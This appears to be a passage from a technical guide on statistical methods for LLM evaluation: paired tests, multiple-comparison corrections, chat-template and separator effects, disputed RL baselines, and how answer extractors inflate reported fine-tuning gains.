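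The share of discordant pairs matters as much as the number of questions. If SFT changed the result on only 10% of questions, a benchmark of 216 questions would be enough to detect a 6-point change in score. A small pilot can estimate this share.

Miller gives a more general formula, which also handles several answers per question:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

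Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from sampling different answers to the same question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers sampled per question from each model. With one answer per question from each model, the bracket equals $p_d - \delta^2$, and the formula gives 559 and 2,260 questions for the two gains above.

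Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that miscalculates a variance. The two models' scores each have variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, so the difference between them has variance 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 727 questions, not 969. Neither figure applies to small models that write out an answer, because the example scores the probability of the right answer, which removes all sampling noise. Scoring one written answer as right or wrong is much noisier, which is why it requires the 2,265 questions.

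### Testing an interaction

McNemar's test compares two cells, but an interaction, such as the −12 points in the invented experiment, involves four. Finding that SFT has a significant effect under only one prompt, using a separate test for each, doesn't establish an interaction. For example, with 130 discordant pairs, a 6-point gain has $p = 0.011$ and a 4-point gain has $p \approx 0.10$, but the 2-point difference between them could easily be noise.

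Instead, the evaluator computes the interaction for each question. This is the change in correctness from SFT under the template minus the change under the raw prompt, so it ranges from −2 to 2. A bootstrap then estimates how much its average would vary with a different set of questions:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the original 500, with replacement, keeping the four results for each question together.
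2. Calculate the four scores and the interaction on this new set.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Suppose SFT's 18-point gain with raw prompts came from 110 questions gained and 20 lost. If the changes under the two prompts are unrelated from question to question, the interval is about −12 ± 6.1 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to ± 4.3 points. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation as long as it keeps each question's four results together.

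An interaction is usually harder to detect than a single effect because it includes noise from two comparisons. When the changes are unrelated, detecting an interaction takes nearly twice as many questions as detecting an SFT effect of the same size. An evaluator who plans only for the main comparison may have too few questions to tell whether the protocol changes the SFT effect.

The meaning of a bootstrap interval also depends on what is resampled. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested models on six character-level tasks, such as counting letters and recognising palindromes. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.818, with an interval from 0.512 to 0.989. They resampled the six task scores to get this interval, so its width reflects differences between tasks and doesn't show how uncertain the average is on these particular tasks.

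### Correcting for many cells

The full design has 16 cells, which form 120 pairs. Even if no cells truly differed, testing all 120 pairs at the 0.05 level would produce up to six significant results on average. The six core cells alone form 15 pairs. The best protection against these false positives is to name a few comparisons in advance, such as the effect of each training method under the final protocol, and treat the rest as exploratory.

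The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for all of them. This keeps the probability of any false positives at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can detect more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

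In this invented set of five planned tests, the second p-value is the one for SFT under the template:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | significant with both |
| 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | significant with Holm only |
| 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | not significant, so Holm stops |
| 0.24 | 0.0100 | not reached | not significant |
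| 0.61 | 0.0100 | not reached | not significant |

Neither Holm's method nor Bonferroni's requires the tests to be independent, which matters here because comparisons in a matrix often share a cell. Holm's is a better default than Bonferroni's.

In SyntaxBench, Larni and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 2B to 32B parameters, some both with and without a thinking mode. They compared accuracy on English words with accuracy on random strings in 197 combinations of model, mode, task and number of examples. If the type of string made no difference, about ten of these comparisons would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, 25 remained significant, and accuracy was higher on random strings in 23 of them. The words and the strings were different items, so these comparisons could not be paired.

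Larni and colleagues compared models using McNemar's test with the continuity correction on 18 combinations of task and number of examples. Qwen3.5-9B beat Qwen3.5-2B significantly in 14 of the 18 and never lost. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B differed significantly in only three; the older model won two of these and the newer model won one.

Their paper describes this correction in two ways, though. In the main text, it covers the 18 tests for each pair of models, while in the appendix it covers all pairs of models within each test condition. These families of tests differ in size, so they give different thresholds, and neither covers the whole table. Either choice could be reasonable, but the evaluator needs to pick one before seeing the p-values and report it clearly.

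*evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, includes a reanalysis of a public comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

When a false lead does little harm, evaluators can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Larni and colleagues also report. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. It is better suited to choosing cells for further experiments than to supporting a headline claim.

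### Related questions

All of these calculations assume that questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question translated into several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose the 500 questions in the example were 250 pairs of near-copies, and that each model got the same result on both members of a pair. There would then be only 40 independent gains and 25 independent losses, and the exact p-value would rise from 0.011 to about 0.08.

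Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. The calculation adds up the deviations within each cluster (a passage, say) before squaring them, so errors that go together count together:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\left(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cluster}}(d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

In real results from Anthropic models, clustering made the standard error of a single score 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, which is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the questions. The standard error was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. For an interaction, the bootstrap can correct for clustering by drawing whole clusters instead of single questions.

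### Repeated answers

A model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but the evaluator has to average the scores for each question before comparing them. Counting every answer as a separate question makes the result look more precise than it is. If a deterministic model answered everything four times, the 80 gains and 50 losses would become 320 and 200, and the p-value would fall below one in a million without any new information.

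Wang's measurements suggest that averaging several answers per question is often worthwhile. At ordinary sampling temperatures, sampling answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, models near 50% accuracy had to differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together reduced it to between 2 and 4.

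Averaging more answers per question helps only up to a point, because it can't remove the noise from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and the same slip in the variance corrected, averaging ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 12.9 points to 6.8. Infinitely many answers would still leave it at about 5.7.

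Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs, unless temperature zero is what the evaluator wants to study. Doing so changes the model's behavior and can turn small differences in probability into all-or-nothing differences between questions. It may not remove the variation either. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times and found that the spread between runs at temperature zero was similar to the spread at 0.7, and sometimes wider. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among the other sources of variation.

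Repeating the baseline shows how much a score moves when nobody changes anything. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, did this in a benchmark where an AI agent investigates a simulated production system and recommends a repair. The fix rate is the share of systems for which the repair recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement. Acceptance also requires a correct explanation of the cause. Three large models each repeated the same 54 systems twice under an unchanged protocol:

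| Repeated run | Fix rate, first run to repeat | Exact p | Acceptance, first run to repeat | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, run 2 | 39% to 35% | 0.75 | 17% to 17% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, run 3 | 39% to 39% | 1 | 17% to 19% | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, run 2 | 50% to 35% | 0.039 | 43% to 22% | 0.003 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, run 3 | 50% to 46% | 0.73 | 43% to 31% | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, run 2 | 50% to 59% | 0.27 | 41% to 48% | 0.34 |
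| GPT-6 Astra, run 3 | 50% to 50% | 1 | 41% to 39% | 1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's fix rate fell by 15 points in its second run. The reported figures imply that it repaired ten systems in the first run only and two in the second run only, which gives $p = 0.039$. If someone had edited the prompt between those runs, they would probably have attributed the drop to the edit.

After a correction for the 12 tests in the table, this result is no longer significant, but the drop in acceptance still is, because its p-value of 0.003 is just below the threshold of 0.0042. Chen and colleagues present the drop as variation between runs. It might be a rare accident, or something might have affected many answers in one run, such as a change in the hosted service. McNemar's test could detect the effect of such a change but couldn't identify the cause.

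The first run can also distort later comparisons. Chen and colleagues used it as the baseline when they tested changes to the protocol, including one that gave the agent its full conversation history. With that change, GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance was 43%, the same as in its first run but 11 points above its three-run average of 32%. The first run may have been high by chance, so the matching scores don't show that the full history made no difference.

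### Training runs

A significant score difference between an original model and one fine-tuned model is evidence about those two sets of weights. It can't establish the effect of the training method, because retraining with a different random seed would produce different weights and possibly a different score. Adding test questions doesn't solve this, since it only makes the measurement of the same trained model more precise.

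Variation between training runs can be large compared with the gains that researchers report. If the SFT in the invented example varied as much between runs as Li's most variable method at 3B, the interval for its effect would widen from 6 ± 4.4 to about 6 ± 5.9 points. This estimate is rough because it uses a figure from another experiment, and we can't check it with a single run.

With several training runs, the evaluator can calculate the gain for each and use a t-interval, which allows for the small number of runs. If three runs gain 3, 6 and 9 points, the average is 6 and the 95% interval is 6 ± 7.5. Five runs with the same average and standard deviation would give 6 ± 3.7. These intervals cover variation in training but treat the questions as fixed. A bootstrap that resamples both runs and questions can include both sources of uncertainty, though it is unreliable with only a few runs.

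The training seed affects some benchmark scores more than others. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, so the seeds had produced models with different abilities. Fewer pairs differed significantly on HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

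Averaging several checkpoints from one training run does not replace new runs. Wang compared two training curves on 500 software-repair tasks. Averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) from 1.7 to 3.5. This is much stronger evidence that those two runs differed, but each method still had only one run.

### Significance and cause

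A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split, but it doesn't show what caused the split. In SyntaxBench, for example, Qwen3.6-27B classified 800 strings as palindromes or not after seeing four solved examples. It scored 95.2% without its thinking mode and 88.6% with it. The published figures imply that 55 answers went from right to wrong with thinking on and 2 went from wrong to right, which is far too uneven to put down to chance.

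Every response was readable, so unreadable answers don't explain the loss. But Larni and colleagues point out that switching modes also changes the chat template and the response length, and the token limit was 2,048 without thinking and 8,192 with it. The test therefore shows that the switch as a whole lowered accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

McNemar's test receives only a 1 or a 0 for each response, so it can't distinguish a newly correct answer from one that the original model also gave but the extractor couldn't read. The 80 questions that the fine-tuned model gained in the invented example could therefore include both kinds. The discordant questions are the best place to start looking for the difference, because the evaluator can check whether the original model's response already contained the right answer.

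## Matching the chat protocol

Two models can disagree on a question just because the prompt suited only one of them. Checking for this before reading any answers is worthwhile because it takes little work and a badly matched template can lower a model's score by more than 20 points.

### Printing the prompt

The benchmark's code, the chat template and the tokenizer, which turns the finished text into a list of token numbers, can each add to the prompt the evaluator wrote. For a few questions in every cell, the evaluator should save the token numbers the model receives and convert them back to text with the special tokens visible. The numbers are worth keeping because the text looks the same whether a role marker entered the prompt as one special token or as a string of ordinary characters. A chat model learned to respond to the special token and may treat the ordinary characters as part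 of the question.

A prompt in a chat template should end with the marker that opens the model's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message. Another common fault is a doubled start-of-text token, which occurs when the template and the tokenizer each add one.

The system message is an instruction that comes before the user's first message. If it is left empty, some templates insert a default, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's request for a boxed answer. Some also insert the current date, so the same code sends different prompts on different days. Fine-tuning software may save a new template with the trained weights, and loading each model's default template then gives the original and fine-tuned models different prompts.

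Stop tokens need the same check. A base model usually ends a document with one token, while a chat model ends its turn with a different one. If the testing program recognises only the first, a chat model can run on past its answer, and the extractor may take the answer from the extra text.

Templates can even include the start of the model's answer. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* (2025), lewtun, a member of the Open R1 project, investigated why DeepSeek's small reasoning models didn't seem to learn from a reward for correct formatting when Qwen and Llama models did so almost immediately. The reward required an opening and a closing tag around the reasoning. When lewtun asked a 1.5B DeepSeek model for the sum of 1 and 1, its output contained only the closing tag, because the template had already put the opening one in the prompt. The reward program checked only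 that output, so it had little chance of finding both tags. The template also deleted all of the reasoning when it was applied again to the finished conversation, keeping only the text after the closing tag.

One fix was to put the missing tag back before scoring, and the project eventually let users supply their own template. Removing the pre-filled tag could have caused a different problem because, as another participant in the discussion explained, without it these models tend to revert to the format of the chat models they came from.

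### What the template costs

Once the prompts are correct, the evaluator can run every checkpoint under every plausible protocol. For a small model, these protocols are usually the raw question, the official template with and without its default system message, and the prompt from training. Running two checkpoints on 500 questions under all four protocols produces 4,000 answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and templated prompts on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The "Instruct" models below are the developers' own chat-trained versions. Every model generated its most probable token at each step.

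| MATH-500 accuracy | No template | Official template | Effect of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | −21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | −27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | −4.8 |

The template makes little difference to the scores of the chat-trained Qwen models but lowers those of the two base models by over 20 points each. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and testing, since the base models weren't trained on dialogue templates. The method of choosing tokens doesn't explain it, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still fell from 68.5% to 48.8% when they averaged 16 randomly sampled answers per question.

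As a result, the apparent benefit of chat training depends heavily on the template. For the mathematics model, the gain is 31.6 points with the template and 11.4 with raw prompts. For the general model, it is 32.2 points with the template, about six times the 5.2 points with raw prompts.

The template can also raise scores. On Minerva Math, another mathematics test (272 problems), it raised the scores of all three Instruct models by about 5.5 points but lowered those of both base models by about 5.

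A high score from a raw prompt isn't necessarily a better measure of mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues also found signs that Qwen2.5 models had memorised many MATH-500 problems, so part of the 72.2% may be recall that the template disrupts. If so, 72.2% is a poor estimate of how the model handles new problems, but it is still the right baseline for a trained model tested on the same questions.

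### One prompt for all, or each model's best

An evaluator with a grid of scores still has to decide which two to compare. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct leads the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 6.3 points when both get a raw prompt and by 17.3 when both get the template. The lead is 11.8 points when each model gets the prompt it scores better with, which is the raw prompt for the base model and the template for the Instruct model.

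All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A team whose software always applies the template will see the 17.3-point improvement if it swaps only the weights. Someone deciding whether the training was worth doing needs the 11.8-point figure, because changing the prompt would have recovered the other 5.5 points without any training.

By definition, a capability gain must be measured with the same protocol for both models, and a best-prompt comparison adds a stricter test. If a gain appears under a shared prompt but disappears when the original model gets its own best prompt, a better prompt could have achieved the same result as the training. The training can still be useful, since users don't always control the prompt, but the gain is weak evidence that the model reasons better.

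A shared prompt may favor a model that trained on it, while omitting the template tests chat-trained models outside their usual format. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) used no template in their main experiments on 30 models with 7B to 70B parameters, because some of the models had none. They scored the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't need to write anything. This is a reasonable way to treat such a mixed group alike, and they report results with templates separately. A model's official template isn't necessarily its best prompt either, as the base Qwen models show.

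The evaluator should choose each model's best prompt using questions that don't count towards the final score. Suppose five prompts would all give a model 50% in the long run. On 500 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the highest of the five would be about 2.6 points too high on average if their errors were unrelated. The real figure is usually lower because the prompts share the same questions, which makes their errors related. Both models should also get the same number of candidate prompts, because trying five on the trained model and one on the original would produce a small gain even if training had changed nothing.

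Two hundred questions are enough to choose the best prompt if the prompts' scores differ as much as they do in Wu and colleagues' results. When the scores are close, the evaluator may pick the second-best prompt by mistake, but this lowers the score very little.

### The separator between examples

"Every plausible protocol" can't be taken literally, because there are too many of them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and new lines, and put the examples and the question inside the chat template each time. These are the MMLU results for three chat-trained models:

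| MMLU accuracy | Best separator | Worst separator | Mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |

Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to this choice. The gap between the best and worst separators was 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 45.6 points for GPT-4o.

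These gaps are larger than an evaluator is likely to see, because they compare the best and worst of 30 attempts. The standard deviation across separators was between 3.7 and 6.0 points for the three models in the table, so two arbitrary choices would usually differ by much less than 20 points. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Still, a difference of 4 or 5 points is as large as many of the gains papers report from fine-tuning.

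Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples helped a lot in some cases, raising the average for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama model on chat data with randomly varied separators, but it remained just as sensitive to the choice of separator, perhaps because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

A new line is a sensible choice for a fine-tuning experiment because it worked well across all three model families, and it should be kept the same in every cell. As with the planned comparisons, the evaluator should write down the list of protocols before seeing any scores.

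### Baselines that were too low

A 2025 dispute over reinforcement learning depended on how one model scored before that training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that RLVR with correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points, and that random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. The second result attracted a lot of attention because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

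In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the scores that this paper and six other popular ones reported for their original models with scores from the models' developers or from a separate study that had re-evaluated models in a standard way. In most of the papers, the original model's reported score was well below the other published scores, and in several the trained model scored lower than a properly tested original. Chandak and colleagues argue that much of the improvement these papers credited to reinforcement learning could be achieved without changing any weights. The simple remedies they list include the right prompt format, better answer parsing, the recommended sampling temperature, an equal token limit and a few solved examples.

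Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* puts the disputed baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the re-evaluation. Two other reinforcement-learning papers support the higher figure, with baselines of 63.6% and 64.8%. In the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a reader defended the lower baseline by citing the 55.4% in Qwen's own report. That figure is harder to use because it comes from the full MATH test with four solved examples, not from MATH-500.

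Some of the official scores that Chandak and colleagues rely on used solved examples in the prompt, while some of the trained models answered without any. They concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training. That's reasonable if the claim is about reasoning ability, but the comparison doesn't show how much the training added under a shared protocol.

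The same reader's stronger objection was that a more careful test might add 15 points to the trained model as well as the original, which would leave the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting both models would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the trained weights had not been released. The reader rightly concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims. This does not show that the claims were wrong, because correcting only the baseline leaves the size of the gain unknown.

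Wu and colleagues followed the same experimental set-up and measured a score of 50.6% with the template, close to the disputed 49.4%, so the template probably explains most of the low baseline. They conclude that the apparent gains from RLVR come largely from the model adapting to the template, and only bring it back to the score it could already reach without one.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain this would explain. Adding the reported gains to 49.4% gives final scores of 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. The gain that remains depends on the starting score:

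| Starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain with random rewards | Gain with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 49.4%, the disputed baseline | +21.4 | +29.1 |
| 64.3%, the re-evaluation | +6.5 | +14.2 |
| 72.2%, Wu and colleagues, no template | −1.4 | +6.3 |

When the baseline is the no-template score, the gain from random rewards disappears and the gain from correct rewards shrinks by nearly four-fifths, to 6.3 points. That remaining gain doesn't fit Wu and colleagues' conclusion that training merely restores the earlier score, but the subtraction mixes results from different laboratories, and other differences in testing could easily account for a few points. The trained model's score without the template would settle the matter. If training raised that score too, the table understates the gain.

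Wu and colleagues also found that the same kinds of training gave only marginal gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. This fits the template explanation, because the template lowers that model's score by just 1.4 points, which leaves almost nothing for training to recover. But the model already scores above 80%, so it also has less room to improve.

Shao and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. The abstract for the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. But the team's later work, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports the critics on the main point. It reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. If that means percentage points and the default prompt gives about 49.4%, the irrelevant prompt would take the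 model to roughly 69%, within two points of the result from random rewards. The page also links to released models, so other researchers should now be able to run the comparison the reader asked for.

Low baselines can also make methods other than reinforcement learning look better than they are. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* re-examined a system in which a small network, called a router, chooses which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. The original study reported that the router improved accuracy. In the reproduction, this gain came only from correcting the format of the model's answers, and using one arrangement of layers for every question did better than the router. With a prompt that already produced the right format, the router's first choice on all six models was to run the layers in their normal order.

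### Several answers per question

The protocol also affects scores that allow a model more than one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. Researchers use it to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only helps it find solutions it could already produce in fewer attempts. A crossover, in which the original model overtakes the trained one once both get enough attempts, favours the second explanation.

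A badly matched template can hide a crossover. Suppose it cuts the original model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 5% per attempt. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts then falls from 81% to 56%. The original model now needs about twice as many attempts to do equally well, so an experiment that stops at 16 may miss the crossover. *Pass@k is not a property of a model* (Chilaka and colleagues, 2026), which Lyu cites, states the general point in its title, and its subtitle lists prompt format, decoding and statistical power as the things to examine.

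Some crossovers survive careful testing. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) used 1,060 new competition problems, a limit of 32,000 tokens and a statistical test of the whole pass@k curve. It confirmed crossovers for two 1.5B models trained with RLVR, which the original model overtook at between about 11 and 63 attempts, and found none for two 7B models. In separate controlled runs on 3,000 new problems, the GRPO model fell behind the original model from about 200 attempts onwards, while the SFT model stayed ahead throughout. The new problems make memorisation an unlikely explanation, and the high token limit leaves most answers room to finish. But these results don't show how far a different template would move the crossover, so an evaluator who wants to use pass@k as evidence about training should measure the original model's curve with both its best prompt and the shared one.

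## Scoring the same outputs with a second answer extractor

Even with the right prompts, two models' scores can differ because of the program that extracts their answers. Two 7B models both gave Anna's running speed as 5 m/s, but the extractor marked one right and the other wrong because it reads only boxed answers. To measure how much of a reported gain comes from cases like this, the evaluator scores the same responses again with an extractor that can read both models' answers. This requires no further training. Lyu spent about 30 hours of GPU time generating responses for a study of seven pairs of models, but the scoring ran on a laptop.

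### The procedure

1. Save the full text of every response and note whether it hit the token limit.
2. Score both models' responses with the original extractor. The difference between the scores is the reported gain.
3. Score the same responses with a second extractor, which applies the same rules to both models and covers the ways in which each usually states its answer.
4. Count a response with no readable answer as wrong, and record how often this happens for each model.
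5. Ask independent readers, ideally people, to check a random sample.

The second extractor should read only explicitly stated answers. For multiple-choice questions, Lyu's extractor looks for a letter in a box, then after "the answer is", then after "Answer:", then alone on a line, and finally after "option" or "choice". It uses the first pattern in this order that occurs anywhere in the response and takes the last match for that pattern. If it finds none, it returns nothing.

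An extractor that accepts too much can favour one model. Lyu also tried a looser extractor that accepted whatever followed "answer is" or an equals sign. For one pair of models on MMLU, it extracted an answer from 80.4% of the original model's responses and 99.8% of the trained model's, and the measured gain was 14.2 points. With the explicit rules, those rates were 93.4% and 96.0%, and the gain was 3.8 points.

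Counting unreadable responses as wrong keeps both models on the same questions. Otherwise a model could raise its score by being unreadable on the hard ones. The drawback is that a correct answer in an unusual form counts as wrong, so the evaluator should report each model's extraction rate, which is the share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer. A score is then the product of two numbers:

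$$\text{accuracy} = \text{extraction rate} \times \text{accuracy of the readable answers}$$

If only the first number rises after training, the model either states its answer more readably or states one more often. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, but you can usually do so by reading some of the original model's unreadable responses.

The readers should see the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model. Reading a random sample lets the evaluator estimate how often the extractor is wrong. Reading the responses on which the two extractors disagree is a better way to find bugs, but it doesn't give an overall error rate.

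Rescoring saved responses can also show whether a surprising result comes from scoring or from generation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, 24% of a model's responses left out the requested answer line in one run, but only 1.1% did in a later run. Rescoring the old responses gave 24.1% again, so the scorer hadn't changed. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning in the new run.

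### Format gain and format share

The format gain is the reported gain minus the gain that the second extractor finds in the same responses. The format share is the format gain as a fraction of the reported gain:

$$D = g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{second}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

Lyu tested Anna's two models, Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained version, on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. These are the gains that different extractors report from the same 1,000 responses:

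| Extractor | What it reads | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Two box-only extractors | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's second extractor | A box or an explicit statement | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals' extractor | A line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

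That share is probably too low. The second extractor found no answer in 56 of the original model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor extracted the correct letter, often because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting these 43 answers raises the original model's score from 78.4% to 87.0%, while the trained model scores about 88% with either extractor. Independent readers who checked 80 questions found the two models equally accurate, at 90% each. Eighty questions are too few to rule out a small gain, but a gain of 9.8 points looks too high.

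The name of an extractor doesn't fully specify it. With Qwen2.5-Math's extraction function alone, the measured gain on these responses is 12.8 points. The gain is 1.0 points with another step from the same repository, which searches the text for a letter when the function hasn't returned one.

After rescoring, the evaluator should also repeat the paired test. In the invented experiment, fine-tuning gained 80 questions and lost 50. If the second extractor finds that the original model had already stated the right answer on 24 of the 80, and changes nothing else, 56 gains and 50 losses remain. The score gain then falls from 6 points to 1.2, which makes the format share 80%, and the exact p-value rises from 0.011 to about 0.63.

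### The format share on four 7B pairs

Each of Lyu's seven pairs is a public base model and a version of it trained with RLVR, with no SFT in between. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, with and without a sentence asking for a boxed answer. The main result covers MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. None of these three is a mathematics test, although the training rewards were for mathematics. Lyu scored the multiple-choice responses with four extractors from public code.

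Lyu defines a comparison as one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. The main result includes a comparison only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its reported gain was at least 2 points. The second extractor also had to extract answers from at least half of each model's responses, and its extraction rates for the two models could differ by no more than 20 points. Forty-six comparisons from four 7B pairs met these conditions. Two of the pairs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B, though the Mistral pair supplied only two comparisons.

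The average reported gain was 22.5 points, and the second extractor found 4.0. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. (Pooling divides the total format gain by the total reported gain, so a comparison with a tiny reported gain can't dominate the result.)

The cause was mostly where the models put their answers. In these four pairs, the original models included a box in 29.5% of the responses that the second extractor could read, while the trained models did so in 66.9%. The original models usually stated the answer in a sentence. The difference was larger on questions where neither model reached the token limit, so cut-off responses don't explain it.

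On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the original and trained models boxed nearly every answer, the format gain was close to zero. In the comparisons with a clear gain, the average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the second extractor. Some extractors understated the gain. With Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, it was 7.6 points on the same comparisons, so the format gain was negative.

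Lyu changed the choices behind the 82% one at a time:

| What changed | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Only the prompt without that request | 86% |
| Every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
| Only Qwen2.5-Math's extractor for the reported gain | 56% |
| Independent readers instead of the second extractor | 77% |

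The fourth row matters because requiring a clear reported gain tends to select comparisons in which the extractor favored the trained model. The fifth row shows the largest change. When the first extractor already searches the text, a second one has fewer missed answers to find.

Two Claude models served as the independent readers of 2,720 responses, and a third settled the 51 cases in which they disagreed or one gave no reading. The readers agreed with the second extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found a letter. Where it had found nothing, they often found an answer, and these answers were correct more often for the trained models, so the readers' format share is lower. The comparison between readers and extractor was inconclusive by the criteria Lyu had set in advance, so the sample can't show whether 77% and 82% really differ. No person has read the responses, and the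 readers could share mistakes because they all come from one family of models.

### Where the 82% does not apply

The 82% doesn't describe other researchers' published gains, because 97.6% of the reported gain came from extractors that look for a boxed answer first, and their own repositories don't use them this way on these three tests. SimpleRL-Zoo, the release that three of the four pairs came from, reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's responses from the same two models, where the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the second extractor and −12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's. The release used a different prompt and sampling method, so none of these figures can be subtracted from its 18.6-point gain. Published results could still have the same problem, because 13 of the 17 that Lyu surveyed came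 from extracting answers from generated text.

The result also did not carry over to a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with another recipe, the format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. Lyu had declared beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. When prompted to box its answers, the 32B base model nearly always did, so training had little to change. Without that instruction, the trained model boxed only 14.8% of its answers. This pair also came from another laboratory, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. The result also depends on the software. Running Qwen2.5-Math's extraction function without its extra step would have made the share 44%.

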